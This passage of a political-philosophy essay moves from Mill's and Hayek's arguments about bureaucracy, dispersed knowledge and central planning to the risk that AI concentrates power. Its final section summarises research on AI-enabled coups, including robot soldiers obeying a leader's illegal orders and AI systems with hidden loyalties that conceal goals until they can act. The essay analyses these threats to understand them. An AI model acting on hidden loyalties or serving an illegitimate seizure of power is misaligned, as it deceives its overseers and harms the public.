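Mill also saw much to admire in bureaucracy. In *Of the Infirmities and Dangers to Which Representative Government Is Liable*, the sixth chapter of his 1861 book, he defined it as government by people who govern as a profession. He argued that the only unelected governments with lasting political skill had been bureaucracies in this sense. He included ancient Rome and Venice because the nobles who ruled them made public business their life's work. In his view, such governments accumulate experience, work from well-tested principles, and ensure that the people in charge have the practical knowledge they need.

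Mill thought that routine usually destroyed bureaucratic governments. Officials keep applying a rule after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, and the mediocre majority, who want to do only what they have learned, hold back their few original colleagues. Mill called the result a "pedantocracy". In *On Liberty* he added that the same officials sometimes make the opposite mistake and rush into a half-examined scheme because one of their leaders likes it. He thought that only criticism from equally able people outside the service could prevent both faults.

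Mill's example of a cure was the reform of the Post Office. Rowland Hill, a schoolmaster, had proposed a cheap, uniform rate of postage, which the Post Office resisted. An elected government gave Hill a job there and made the officials carry out his ideas. Mill thought this could have happened only under popular government or, by rare accident, under a highly intelligent despot. Hill needed a government that could overrule the officials, since they had already heard his arguments and still resisted. Riley (2007), who defends Mill against the charge that he wanted rule by a trained elite, emphasises that Mill thought even skilled officials would decay unless the people both criticised and controlled them.

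If this is correct, a bureaucracy needs free critics even to do its own work well, so a ruler who cared only about efficiency would have a reason to tolerate them. That reason may not be strong enough, because Mill said the decay would come "sooner or later", and an autocrat may prefer an obedient service that slowly gets worse over his lifetime to critics who could remove him next year.

### Spreading power and centralising information

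Mill thought no fixed rule could settle how much a government should do. His practical standard was to spread power as widely as efficiency allowed, but to centralise information as far as possible and distribute it from the centre. Cicalese describes how Mill started out as a follower of the reformer Jeremy Bentham, favouring centralisation, and arrived at this balance in dialogue with Tocqueville.

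Under Mill's plan, voters in each place would elect separate officers for the various local tasks, as New Englanders did. Each branch of local business would also have a central office, which would gather information from every locality and from abroad. It would have a right to know everything the local officers did, and a duty to tell each place what the others had learned. It could insist that officers obey the law, but only the legislature could make it. If an officer broke the law, the central office would have to go to court or ask the local voters to dismiss him. On matters the law did not settle, the officers would use their own judgement and answer to their voters.

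Mill illustrated this with poor relief in England, where local administrators spent a local tax, the poor rate, under the supervision of the Poor Law Board. If one district found a better way to look after sick paupers, the Board would hear about it and tell the others. If a district broke the law, the Board would take it to court. If a district used a lawful method that the Board considered wasteful, the Board could advise against it and even publicly denounce it, but could not forbid it.

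The real Board had more power than this. It could make some rules of its own and force local officials to follow them. Mill accepted these powers as an exception, because local mismanagement had become a habit and a district that allowed pauperism to grow would soon burden its neighbours with it. He thought the same powers would be quite wrong in purely local matters.

Under the plan, people outside the central government would still get the practice that competent critics need, and they could learn from other districts' experience. But the central office's information would also give it power. It could choose what to pass on, or use what it knew to embarrass a local officer who opposed it. Mill gave the office a duty to share its knowledge but did not explain who could enforce that duty.

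Alan Ryan (2007), in *Bureaucracy, Democracy, Liberty*, points out a different difficulty with Mill's rule, which he traces to Bentham. The rule does not work well when places have to coordinate, since there is no point in one town building efficient sewers if the next town will not cooperate. Mill might have replied that sewers are like poor relief, where one town's failure harms its neighbours and so justifies central government in giving orders. But roads, rivers and infectious diseases also cross boundaries, and a government that used this exception wherever it applied could take over much of what Mill wanted to leave to the towns.

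### Mill's own trust in experts

Mill, who had spent thirty-five years as an official of the East India Company, sometimes sided with experts against outsiders. In 1846 he reviewed a book by the French writer Charles Duveyrier and argued that every power in society becomes harmful once it can get its way without being in the right. He was thinking of the growing power of ordinary voters, and as a counterweight he preferred a senate of experienced public servants, like Rome's. In his 1840 review of Tocqueville, he had wanted farmers, people of leisure and scholars to balance the commercial middle class. The principle in both reviews is that the strongest group needs opponents strong enough to make it justify itself, and in a country run by officials those opponents have to come from outside the government.

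Mill's plans for Parliament are harder to reconcile with *On Liberty*. He thought that an assembly of several hundred members, with no special training, was unfit to draft laws. A few experts should draft them, and Parliament should only accept or reject the result. Ryan points out that Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, which would have made his Parliament about as competent as any assembly has ever been, yet he would not let its members change a bill. Mill also admired the citizens of ancient Athens, who decided on war and peace for themselves. Ryan concludes that Mill never resolved the tension between self-government for its own sake, which involves much trial and error, and rational administration, which aims to eliminate error.

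Van Waarden (2016), in *John Stuart Mill on Civil Service Recruitment*, argues that Mill considered expert bureaucracy compatible with democracy. Mill's 1861 book supports this reading, since he wanted trained people to do the work of government and the people's representatives to choose, watch and, when necessary, control them.

However, Mill also believed that people judge public business badly when they have no practical experience of it. A member of Parliament who never drafts a law may not recognise a bad draft, and then his power to reject it is of little use. He could bring experience from a town council or a business, though it would help him less with other legislation than with a railway bill. Van Waarden seems to be right that Mill saw no contradiction here, but Ryan's criticism stands because Mill did not explain how the representatives would become good enough judges of the experts.

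### Able states and able critics

Competent states have often had equally competent critics outside them. Britain made competitive examinations the normal way into its civil service in 1870, and after the Second World War it nationalised the Bank of England, the coal mines and the railways. Newspapers, opposition parties and private firms went on criticising the government, often knowledgeably, and later governments sold many of the nationalised industries.

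This does not refute Mill, because Britain never met his full condition. Able people could always make a career in private insurers, newspapers and companies. But he wrote as if every additional task the state took on made people more dependent, and the British case suggests that a state can take on a great many tasks before its critics disappear.

A public salary does not always make people dependent either. A judge or a state university professor can safely criticise a government that cannot dismiss them or block their promotion. Mill's description suggests this, since the employees in his imaginary country looked to the government for "every rise in life". A government could also control private universities through grants and licences.

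State action can also increase the number of independent people. Charles Dupont-White, a French writer whom Mill reviewed in 1862, argued that the state had to grow as society advanced, because only the state could free slaves, wives, children and debtors from the absolute power of private masters. Mill agreed that the state should end such wrongful authority. He doubted that freed people needed the state's continuing supervision, but admitted that Parliament had found it necessary to limit working hours and ban the employment of young children. His argument is therefore against *unnecessary* additions to government power, and reasonable people can disagree widely about which are necessary.

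### Reformers who meet the veto

Officials can use the tacit veto against an elected government as easily as against a tsar. Mill wrote that reformers brought to power by popular institutions would also fail if the officials opposed them. A veto that protects against tyrants may also protect a wasteful department from voters who have good reason to change it.

In 1861, two years after *On Liberty*, the tsar's government freed the serfs. Ryan notes that Mill regarded this as a step forward but complained that it did nothing to give the peasants access to land. The reform suggests that a determined tsar could get more done, despite the officials' veto, than Mill's account implies. It does not directly contradict Mill, because he was writing about reforms that hurt the officials, and here the landowners had more to lose.

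Mill's remedy would weaken the bureaucracy's veto. If a country has many able people outside the government, officials who refuse to cooperate are easier to replace, as happened at the Post Office when Hill arrived. This helps an elected reformer, but it could also help a tyrant, who would no longer have to bargain with the old officials. The tyrant would still have to persuade the outsiders to work for him, and they could refuse because they had other ways to earn a living, which the tsar's officials did not. Refusals by many separate people would probably protect the public better than a single organisation's veto, because people could object to what the ruler wanted to do, and not only to harm to the organisation. This protection is not certain, because plenty of able people have served tyrants for good pay.

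### Machines in place of officials

Advanced AI could remove two limits on a ruler's power that Mill describes. The tsar had to tolerate his officials' tacit veto because nobody else could do their work. If AI systems could do it and reliably obeyed him, he could dismiss every official who delayed and still get the work done. Such systems would help an elected reformer facing an obstructive department, but they would help at least as much with an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately and uses AI for work that earlier plotters needed people to do. Mill's other safeguard, a supply of able outsiders who could decline to serve, would also fail, because the ruler would not need their help.

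AI could also leave the public without competent critics, even if the government hired none of them. Mill's imaginary state had to recruit able people one at a time, and some would always have preferred another career. A government or company with much better AI systems than anyone else would have an advantage in ability wherever people chose to work. Journalists, engineers and professors would still be outside and free to speak. But if they could not follow how the systems reached their decisions, or test whether the results were right, they would be as poorly equipped to criticise as Mill's public. They might also lose the experience that he thought critics needed, because machines would be doing the work in private firms and town halls as well.

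Critics do not have to be as able in every respect as the people they criticise. Finding a mistake in a finished plan is often easier than making the plan, which is why Mill could expect an elected assembly to supervise experts. Outsiders with good AI systems of their own could check more than they could unaided, but they would still need to see what the government or company was doing. Mill trusted the centre to share what it knew, so his rule on information would have to apply to the centre itself. The people who now evaluate AI models from outside the companies need both enough ability to judge a system and enough access to examine it.

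If Mill was right about pedantocracy, whoever owned the best AI systems would also suffer from the lack of critics. A government that used one system in every department could make the same mistake in all of them, and there might be nobody outside able to find it.

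## Hayek on dispersed knowledge, and whether AI lets a centre plan

Mill wanted a central office to gather information from every district and pass it on. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who taught at the London School of Economics, doubted that any office could gather the information that matters most in running an economy. He also argued that an office in charge of the whole economy would control everything else in people's lives. He made these arguments in separate works, though people often treat them as one. Advanced AI threatens the argument about knowledge far more than the argument about power.

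### What a planner cannot know

Hayek's argument about knowledge belongs to the socialist calculation debate, which Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, opened in 1920 by arguing that a socialist state could not work out how to use resources efficiently. If the state owned every mine and factory, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no genuine prices, and planners could not compare the costs of different methods of production. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

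Hayek answered them in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that somebody who had all the relevant facts could find the best use of resources by logic alone, but he objected that nobody has them all. The facts exist only as dispersed knowledge, in fragments that are held by many people and often contradict one another.

Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might command most of the scientific knowledge available. But those experts would not know which cargo ships were about to sail half empty, which machine was standing idle, or where a merchant had surplus stock to lend when a delivery failed. People who make a living from such facts learn them on the job, and they soon go out of date. Hayek thought a board could draw up one plan and keep to it if nothing ever changed. But because things change every day, a board that had to collect these facts before issuing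 orders would always be late.

Hayek didn't think statistics would help much. To compile them, officials have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that such decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices give him most of it. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and its users economise or switch to substitutes. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Demand for the substitutes then rises, so their prices change too, and their users adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people respond sensibly, although hardly any of them know the cause and nobody has given an order.

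Hayek wrote that a person's special knowledge is useful only if the decisions that depend on it are left to him "or are made with his active coöperation". A centre can therefore still plan if the people who know the facts agree to help, but its need for their help gives them some of the power that Mill saw in the tsar's officials.

### What a planner could do

Hayek had made the argument about power a year earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Some planners promised that central direction would apply only to economic matters and leave people free to pursue higher things. Hayek replied that nobody, except perhaps a miser, has purely economic ends, because people want money for the sake of something else. A congregation needs a building, for example, and a newspaper needs paper and presses. An authority that allocates all of these decides which religions have places to worship and which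 opinions are printed, even if no law mentions them.

This authority could control consumption without rationing, because consumers could spend their incomes as they pleased but only on what it had decided to produce. It could also control entry to jobs without assigning anyone to one. By fixing the pay and the entry test for each occupation, it could shut out a person who would gladly have accepted low pay for a chance to prove herself.

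Hayek argued that people in a competitive economy are free because they can turn to somebody else when one supplier or employer refuses them. He concluded that nationalising all property creates a power that nobody had before, since no single owner among many can determine another person's whole position in life. He thought divided ownership protected people who owned nothing. A member of a small religious minority who has no property can still find work with a fellow member who has some, but if the state owns everything, his nominal share in the common property won't help him when an official turns him down.

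### If the planner knew everything

A planning board with an AI system that tracked every idle machine and predicted what each household wanted might match or even exceed the market's output. Hayek's 1945 argument would then fail, but his 1944 argument would be unaffected. The publisher of a dissenting newspaper would still need the board's permission to get paper, and the board would know much more about who wanted to read the newspaper.

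Better knowledge would address one of Hayek's objections to planning. He expected planners to keep their task manageable by sorting people into a few standard categories, so somebody who preferred irregular hours and a small, uncertain income could no longer choose them. An AI planner could accommodate such a person, but her irregular hours would depend on the planner's permission, which it could withdraw.

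Hayek saw that freedom and output might conflict. He admitted that compulsory standardisation could increase production in some fields enough to more than make up for consumers' lost choice, and that people might have to give up such a gain to keep their freedom. He also wrote that modern technology made a planning authority's power "infinitely more dangerous", though it did not make planning necessary.

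Some of *The Road to Serfdom* does depend on the limits of the human mind. Hayek argued that nobody can survey more than a tiny part of what other people need, or give each need its proper weight. AI could extend the survey, but a single plan must also rank the wishes of the motorist who wants wide new roads against those of the walker who wants the countryside left alone. Hayek thought this would take a complete ethical code, which no society has. A machine might report accurately how much each person cares, but somebody would still have to decide whose wishes to prefer.

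The argument about power works well against a single authority that controls nearly all the means of living, but much less well against a large state with many independent employers and suppliers outside it. Hayek claimed that once public authorities directly control more than about half of national income, as they did in Germany in 1928, they indirectly control almost the whole of economic life. Public spending in France has been above that level for most of the past thirty years, yet its citizens can still change jobs, start newspapers and vote governments out. Much of that spending is on pensions and benefits, which people spend as they like.

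Planners' ignorance did not guarantee freedom. The Soviet Union planned its economy for some sixty years without the knowledge Hayek said it needed. The plans worked badly, but the state still dominated its citizens. Ignorance did make central control harder and leave gaps in it, which let factory managers hide spare materials and trade them privately. AI could make control easier and close many of those gaps.

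### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reconsider Hayek's argument about knowledge, assuming that AI will become able to do all the cognitive work people can. They use a standard economic theory of ownership, in which it matters who owns an asset because no contract can cover everything that might happen.

One of their examples is a café franchise with two local managers and a headquarters. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put into work that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the earnings. Each party's share is its Shapley value, the average of what it adds to the total over every order in which the parties could join the business. A manager who could run her café without headquarters gets a larger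 share, so she has more reason to make the effort.

The comparison between local and central ownership depends mainly on two quantities:

- **λ (lambda), the coordination gain.** This is the number by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1. If λ is 1.5, joint direction makes extra effort worth half as much again.
- **α (alpha), local autonomy.** This is the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could achieve with her own café and no headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

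Central ownership affects a manager's incentive in two ways. It multiplies the value of her effort in partnership with headquarters by λ, and this partnership has a weight of one-sixth in her share. It also takes away her fallback, which is worth α and has a weight of one-half. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

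Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. So the first proposition is that if the condition holds, all three parties try harder under central ownership and the business produces more. If α is 0.2, the coordination gain has to exceed 1.6.

The paper's second proposition is its version of Hayek's argument. It assumes that each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot transfer to anyone. If headquarters owns both buildings but has only one manager's cooperation, it gets nothing from the second building. Owning the cafés therefore gives headquarters no extra incentive, whereas owning her café strengthens a manager's incentive, so local ownership produces more however large λ is.

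Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can make this knowledge transferable. Some is already in records that software can now read, some is skill that a system can learn from recordings of experts at work, and some consists of patterns that no person had noticed. They suggest that a shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but that an executive with detailed sales data can now know better than the shopkeeper. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the first proposition applies again, and central ownership does better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

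The model leaves out whether a manager is willing to reveal what she knows. If she expects headquarters to use her knowledge to replace her, she may keep it to herself or not bother to acquire it. This would matter less for what a till or camera records without her help.

### Ten cafés and a limited headquarters

A headquarters that could obtain every fact might still be unable to deal with them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this by supposing that there are N managers and that headquarters can process only K of their cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

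λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the expression in the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process four cafés, N/K is 2.5, so λ has to exceed about 3.1. If it can process all ten, λ only has to exceed 1.24. A coordination gain of 1.5 is slightly too small if headquarters can process eight cafés, where the threshold is 1.56, but large enough if it can process nine, where the threshold is 1.38. Only headquarters' capacity changes between these cases.

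Meeting the condition is enough to guarantee that central ownership produces more, but failing to meet it does not prove that local control is better. With eight cafés and a λ of 1.5, the condition fails, but central ownership might still produce more, for example if the work of headquarters is especially valuable.

The exact thresholds also depend on a harsh assumption. In the equations, a manager adds nothing by working with headquarters alone if headquarters owns her café but cannot process it. A sensible headquarters would let her run the café herself. If such a café kept its ordinary value, without the coordination gain, the threshold at K = 4 would be about 1.6 instead of 3.1, and a λ of 1.5 would be enough with five or more cafés. The threshold falls as K rises under either assumption, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the figures.

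### Cookies, Walmart and the shops on the high street

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the model with evidence from American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct its shops from headquarters. The system forecast the number of customers and prescribed when to mix the dough, what to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

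Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 it linked its shops by satellite to its head office in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could then see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 it had a system that generated orders for each shop and shared sales data with suppliers. Central managers, rather than shop managers, chose what each shop stocked and how much of it.

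Over the same period, large chains took a growing share of the trade:

| Measure of US retailing | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales and jobs in single-shop businesses | about one-half (1977) | about one-third (2007) |
| Share of spending at retailers with fewer than 100 employees | more than one-half (1982) | about one-quarter (2017) |
| Share of sales held by the four largest firms | under 15 per cent (1970s) | over 40 per cent (2025) |

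Studies cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also found that firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

This evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't test it closely. Nearly all of it predates the AI systems in question, so at most it shows what tills, satellites and ordinary software did. The paper's two cases, Mrs. Fields and Walmart, were chosen because they fit. The national figures measure the size of firms, not where decisions are made inside them, and a chain of any size can leave many decisions to its managers or few. Chains may also have grown because they bought more cheaply or merged with rivals. One study cited in the paper attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains opening in more places, which could even give shoppers in a particular town more choice.

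Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and they call for research on whether firms that adopt it then centralise their decisions. In their most direct example, Anthropic let one of its models make the key decisions for a small online shop, and the model lost money and made some absurd choices. This result does not support the theory, though it dates from 2025 and so is weak evidence about current systems.

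### What might keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against centralisation. People may remain better at reading a face, handling an object or dealing with cases too rare to appear often in the training data, though they expect these advantages to shrink. Even if the advantages disappear, distance will still matter because signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth before it brakes, and a trading program next to the exchange can react before one in another city. But a local machine that acts quickly on its owner's instructions is not an independent centre of power, because the owner can take back the task it was given.

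Law and custom could preserve real independence. Competition authorities can block a merger even if the merged firm would be more efficient. Privacy law can stop a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a doctor or a pilot to make the decision. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence. All of these depend on a government willing to enforce them, so they protect better against a dominant company than against a dominant state.

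In his published discussion of the paper, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move power outwards. He points out that in a real franchise, headquarters often has much of the tacit knowledge, such as how to market a product or manage suppliers, while the local manager follows a written manual. If AI made that knowledge transferable, a café owner could forecast demand and manage her stock without a franchiser. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow this way, but they think the centre will still have the advantage where the gains from coordination are large.

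Goldfarb replies that online platforms such as Shopify provide coordination while leaving business decisions to thousands of independent sellers. He also expects AI to spread widely, and notes that about 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. His examples show that a centre can coordinate businesses without managing them. They are less convincing about power, because a seller who reaches all her customers through one platform may set her own prices but still be unable to refuse the platform's terms. The number of people using AI matters less here than the number of suppliers they can choose between, and Goldfarb says the developers' power will be limited only if several competing models remain available.

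### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Some critics doubt that AI could collect all the relevant knowledge even in principle. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig and several other writers, describes a bank manager who senses something is wrong when a local businessman asks for more time to repay a loan. She responds to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that "we can know more than we can tell", called such knowledge tacit.

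The essay concedes that Polanyi counted driving as a tacit skill and that computers now drive cars well. A system can learn from what people do even when they cannot explain it. The essay answers that driving has few ambiguities, whereas lending depends on social meaning, which AI still handles poorly. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute site objected that predictions about what AI will remain bad at have a poor record. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems raised far more in donations than professional canvassers, which suggests that social skill is not a reliable limit on AI either. Many of Hayek's own examples also involve knowledge that people can put into words. The owner of an idle machine can say that it is idle, and a sensor can now report it.

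A better objection is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Hayek later called competition a discovery procedure. The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* explains his idea that competition would be wasted effort if everyone already knew the facts it brings out, just as nobody would hold a race if they knew who was fastest. The essay concludes that central planning is impossible for any authority, human or artificial, and that supercomputers would not have ended the Soviet bread queues.

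This argument goes further than Hayek's 1945 essay, which is mostly about how people adjust to changes that somebody already knows about, like the scarcity of tin. Acemoglu (2023), in Project Syndicate's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, reads even the 1945 essay as claiming that markets help produce new information. But in the sentence he quotes, Hayek says only that no single mind has all the data, so his later work supports the discovery argument better.

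The Cosmos Institute essay with the bank manager also cites the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and most of the company opposed the idea. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched it anyway in 1979. Customers only came to want the Walkman once it existed, so no planner in 1978 could have collected data on that demand, however good his computers were.

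But Morita ran a large company and overruled the people below him, so the story hardly favours local decisions within a firm. A planner can also run experiments. Walmart could try a new product in fifty shops and compare the sales, and an AI planner could run thousands of such trials at once. The discovery argument therefore shows only that somebody has to try things. To show that many independent people have to try them, one must also claim that a single authority would choose too narrow a range of experiments or judge the results too kindly. That claim about how institutions behave is plausible, since a planner who had rejected the Walkman would have had no rival to prove him wrong, but it does not prove that planning is impossible.

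The model includes some creation of knowledge, because a manager's effort can consist of learning what her neighbourhood likes. But it has only one headquarters, so there is no rival chain whose results could show that the whole business is making a mistake. The discovery argument applies most clearly against a single owner of all the cafés in the country, and has less force against someone who owns ten.

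The Cosmos Institute reader who distrusted predictions about AI's weaknesses accepted that complete central planning would not happen, but argued that society could still become much more centralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also predict something closer to this, with larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. A government or company could miss some discoveries and still control most people's livelihoods.

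### Efficient ownership and political liberty

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare forms of ownership by the total value each produces, and that total gives no weight to a person's ability to refuse. In their model, independence is useful only because it encourages effort, and the efficient arrangement removes it when coordination is valuable enough. A manager who owns her café can quarrel with headquarters and keep trading, even if she earns less. If headquarters owns the café, she has to give way or leave. The model may be right about which arrangement produces more sales, but we can't use it to judge whether the extra sales are worth her loss of independence.

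But losing a café does not put her under anyone's domination. A manager who disliked following instructions from Mrs. Fields's computer could look for work elsewhere. Hayek did not object to planning inside a firm that has competitors. He described monopoly, in which an organised industry does its own planning, as a "halfway house" between competition and central planning. People could be reasonably free in a country with many tightly run chains, but not in a country with only one, even if its managers had plenty of discretion. So the model's result about a single firm matters less for liberty than the authors' prediction that industries will become more concentrated.

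Hayek was probably too relaxed about private power. He wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that it could be used to coerce people but never amounted to control over a person's whole life. An employer in a mining town who owned the miners' houses and the only shop may have come close to that. By Hayek's own reasoning, private ownership keeps people safe only when there are many owners.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how economic centralisation could lead to political domination, though they think the outcome depends on whether those who gain power have to answer for it. A few very large firms can lobby more effectively than many small ones, and firms whose AI systems search and summarise the news can influence what voters learn. If AI reduces the rewards of education, people may also acquire fewer of the skills that help them take part in politics, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as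 an open question.

Public discussion of the paper has sometimes missed the difference between Hayek's two arguments. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026), a post on a conservative American site, quotes the columnist Thomas Edsall's claim that AI "blasts a gaping hole in Hayek's thesis". That may prove true of the 1945 thesis. The post's author worries about China and Russia but not about Silicon Valley, because he thinks the people there are unlike Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. But Montesquieu thought that even virtuous people needed limits on their power, and the present owners of Silicon Valley's companies will have successors.

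In 1944 Hayek could tell his readers that freedom would probably require little economic sacrifice. He reported that even many socialist economists had stopped claiming that planning would produce more than a competitive economy and hoped only that it would produce as much. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, keeping decisions in many hands will make goods noticeably more expensive or services noticeably slower, and the sacrifice will grow as AI improves. Hayek thought such a sacrifice worth making. A democracy can choose to make it, for example through competition law, but its politicians would have to defend higher costs to voters who can see a cheaper alternative.

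Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Hayek's sentence about special knowledge but leave out its last words, which are about active cooperation. Those words matter politically because a person whose cooperation the centre needs can refuse or ask for something in return. A shopkeeper who alone knew her customers had a little power over any head office that wanted to sell to them. Once a system has learned what she knows, head office no longer needs her judgement or her consent, and neither would a government with the same kind of system.

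## Rulers who need others to obey, and the AI-enabled coup

A head office that has learned what its shopkeepers know can do without their advice, but it still needs people to carry out its orders, and so does a government. Étienne de La Boétie, who became a judge in Bordeaux, wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* in about 1552 or 1553. In it he asked why a whole nation puts up with a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. The essay was too radical to be published in his lifetime, and scholars still argue about how much his friend Montaigne influenced it.

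He answered that the tyrant borrows the other eyes and hands from his subjects, who supply the spies and soldiers used to watch and beat them. He concluded that nobody has to attack the tyrant, who will fall once enough people stop serving him.

La Boétie gave more than one reason why people go on serving a tyrant. Force makes the first generation submit, but their children grow up knowing nothing else and do willingly what their parents did because they had to. Many people also profit from tyranny, and he called this "the mainspring and the secret of domination". He thought that five or six favourites keep a tyrant safe, rather than guards and weapons, because they share in what he takes. They have about six hundred people under them who profit in the same way, and the six hundred have six thousand, so everyone in the chain has something to lose if the tyrant falls.

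In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the many are always stronger. He concluded that rulers depend on opinion, by which he meant partly people's belief that the government is good for them and partly their belief that it has a right to rule. Hume applied this even to military despotisms, though there the ruler needed only the opinion of his guards. A Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

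Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, quotes Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, and adds the word "popular" in brackets. The addition makes Hume sound more democratic than he was, since Hume's emperor needed his guards' goodwill far more than the public's. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to advanced AI, and he considers the concentration of power the largest risk from AI in the long run. The added word doesn't weaken his argument, because he expects that states may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers or police, and a ruler who could do that would not need even his guards' goodwill.

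### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a committee of eight senior Soviet officials announced that it had taken charge of the country. Its members included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB, so they commanded nearly all the armed force in the Soviet Union. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. They said he was too ill to govern and sent tanks into Moscow.

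The committee did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier. He climbed onto a tank outside the republic's parliament and called the committee's actions illegal, and that evening's television news showed him doing it. Crowds gathered to protect the building, and a few tank crews changed sides. Several senior commanders stalled, much as Mill's Russian officials did with their tacit veto. The KGB's Alpha unit was supposed to storm the parliament, but its officers objected that this would cause a massacre, and the attack never took place. On 21 August, after three young men had died, the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

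Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which covers 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, helps explain why such refusals spread. Singh argues that most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers, so each tries to join the side he expects the rest to join. Plotters win by making their victory look certain, often by seizing a radio station and declaring that they have won. Generals have an advantage because they can call meetings and issue orders that make their success seem settled. Top commanders succeeded in about two-thirds of their attempts, middle-ranking officers in about two-fifths, and low-ranking soldiers in fewer than a third.

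The Moscow plotters held the highest ranks in the country and still lost. They let the news show Yeltsin's defiance, and after that no officer could be sure which side the others would join. But Singh's figures show that refusal to obey protects people less than La Boétie hoped. When senior commanders try to seize power, the rest of the army usually lets them, and many officers who hold back do so because they guess the coup will fail, not to defend the constitution.

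### How AI could replace the plotters' helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the point that soldiers who obey whatever happens do not need to be persuaded that a coup will succeed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that if such a system needed no more computation than a human brain, an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies day and night by 2030. In April 2025 they accepted that these abilities were far beyond existing systems, and that people disagreed widely about whether and when AI would surpass human experts. But they considered such AI likely enough to be worth studying, and many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

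They identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. They do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because developers will probably come under pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms, especially in systems for the army and the government. But they give a military example of how it could still happen. Tension with a rival country leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to give the robots orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey his illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

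Loyal AI systems would also help a leader who had no robot army. Working as officials, they could watch his opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda until elections no longer threatened him. If people went on strike in response, he could replace them with AI.

Forethought's second concern is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve the law and the public but secretly serves one person. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Hidden loyalty could spread further than a single human spy's influence because a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Forethought regards leaders of AI projects as the most likely source, especially if they have replaced the employees who might have noticed. A lawful government could find that it had never controlled its own forces, unlike the Moscow plotters,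 who lost control of units that were openly theirs.

The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have capabilities that nobody else can match. They might keep the best systems to themselves, citing security. If AI also did most AI research, the leading project could pull rapidly ahead of its rivals. Its leaders could then design weapons without human engineers who might warn the authorities, or break into the state's existing military systems. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

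Heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI projects are therefore all possible plotters, but they would start from different positions. A head of state already has the right to command the army but may not know how to alter an AI system, while the head of an AI company may know how to do that but has no authority over soldiers. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a note on her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that researchers disagree about which of these two is the main danger. Others worry more about economic pressure than about deliberate plots. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that could happen without a plotter.

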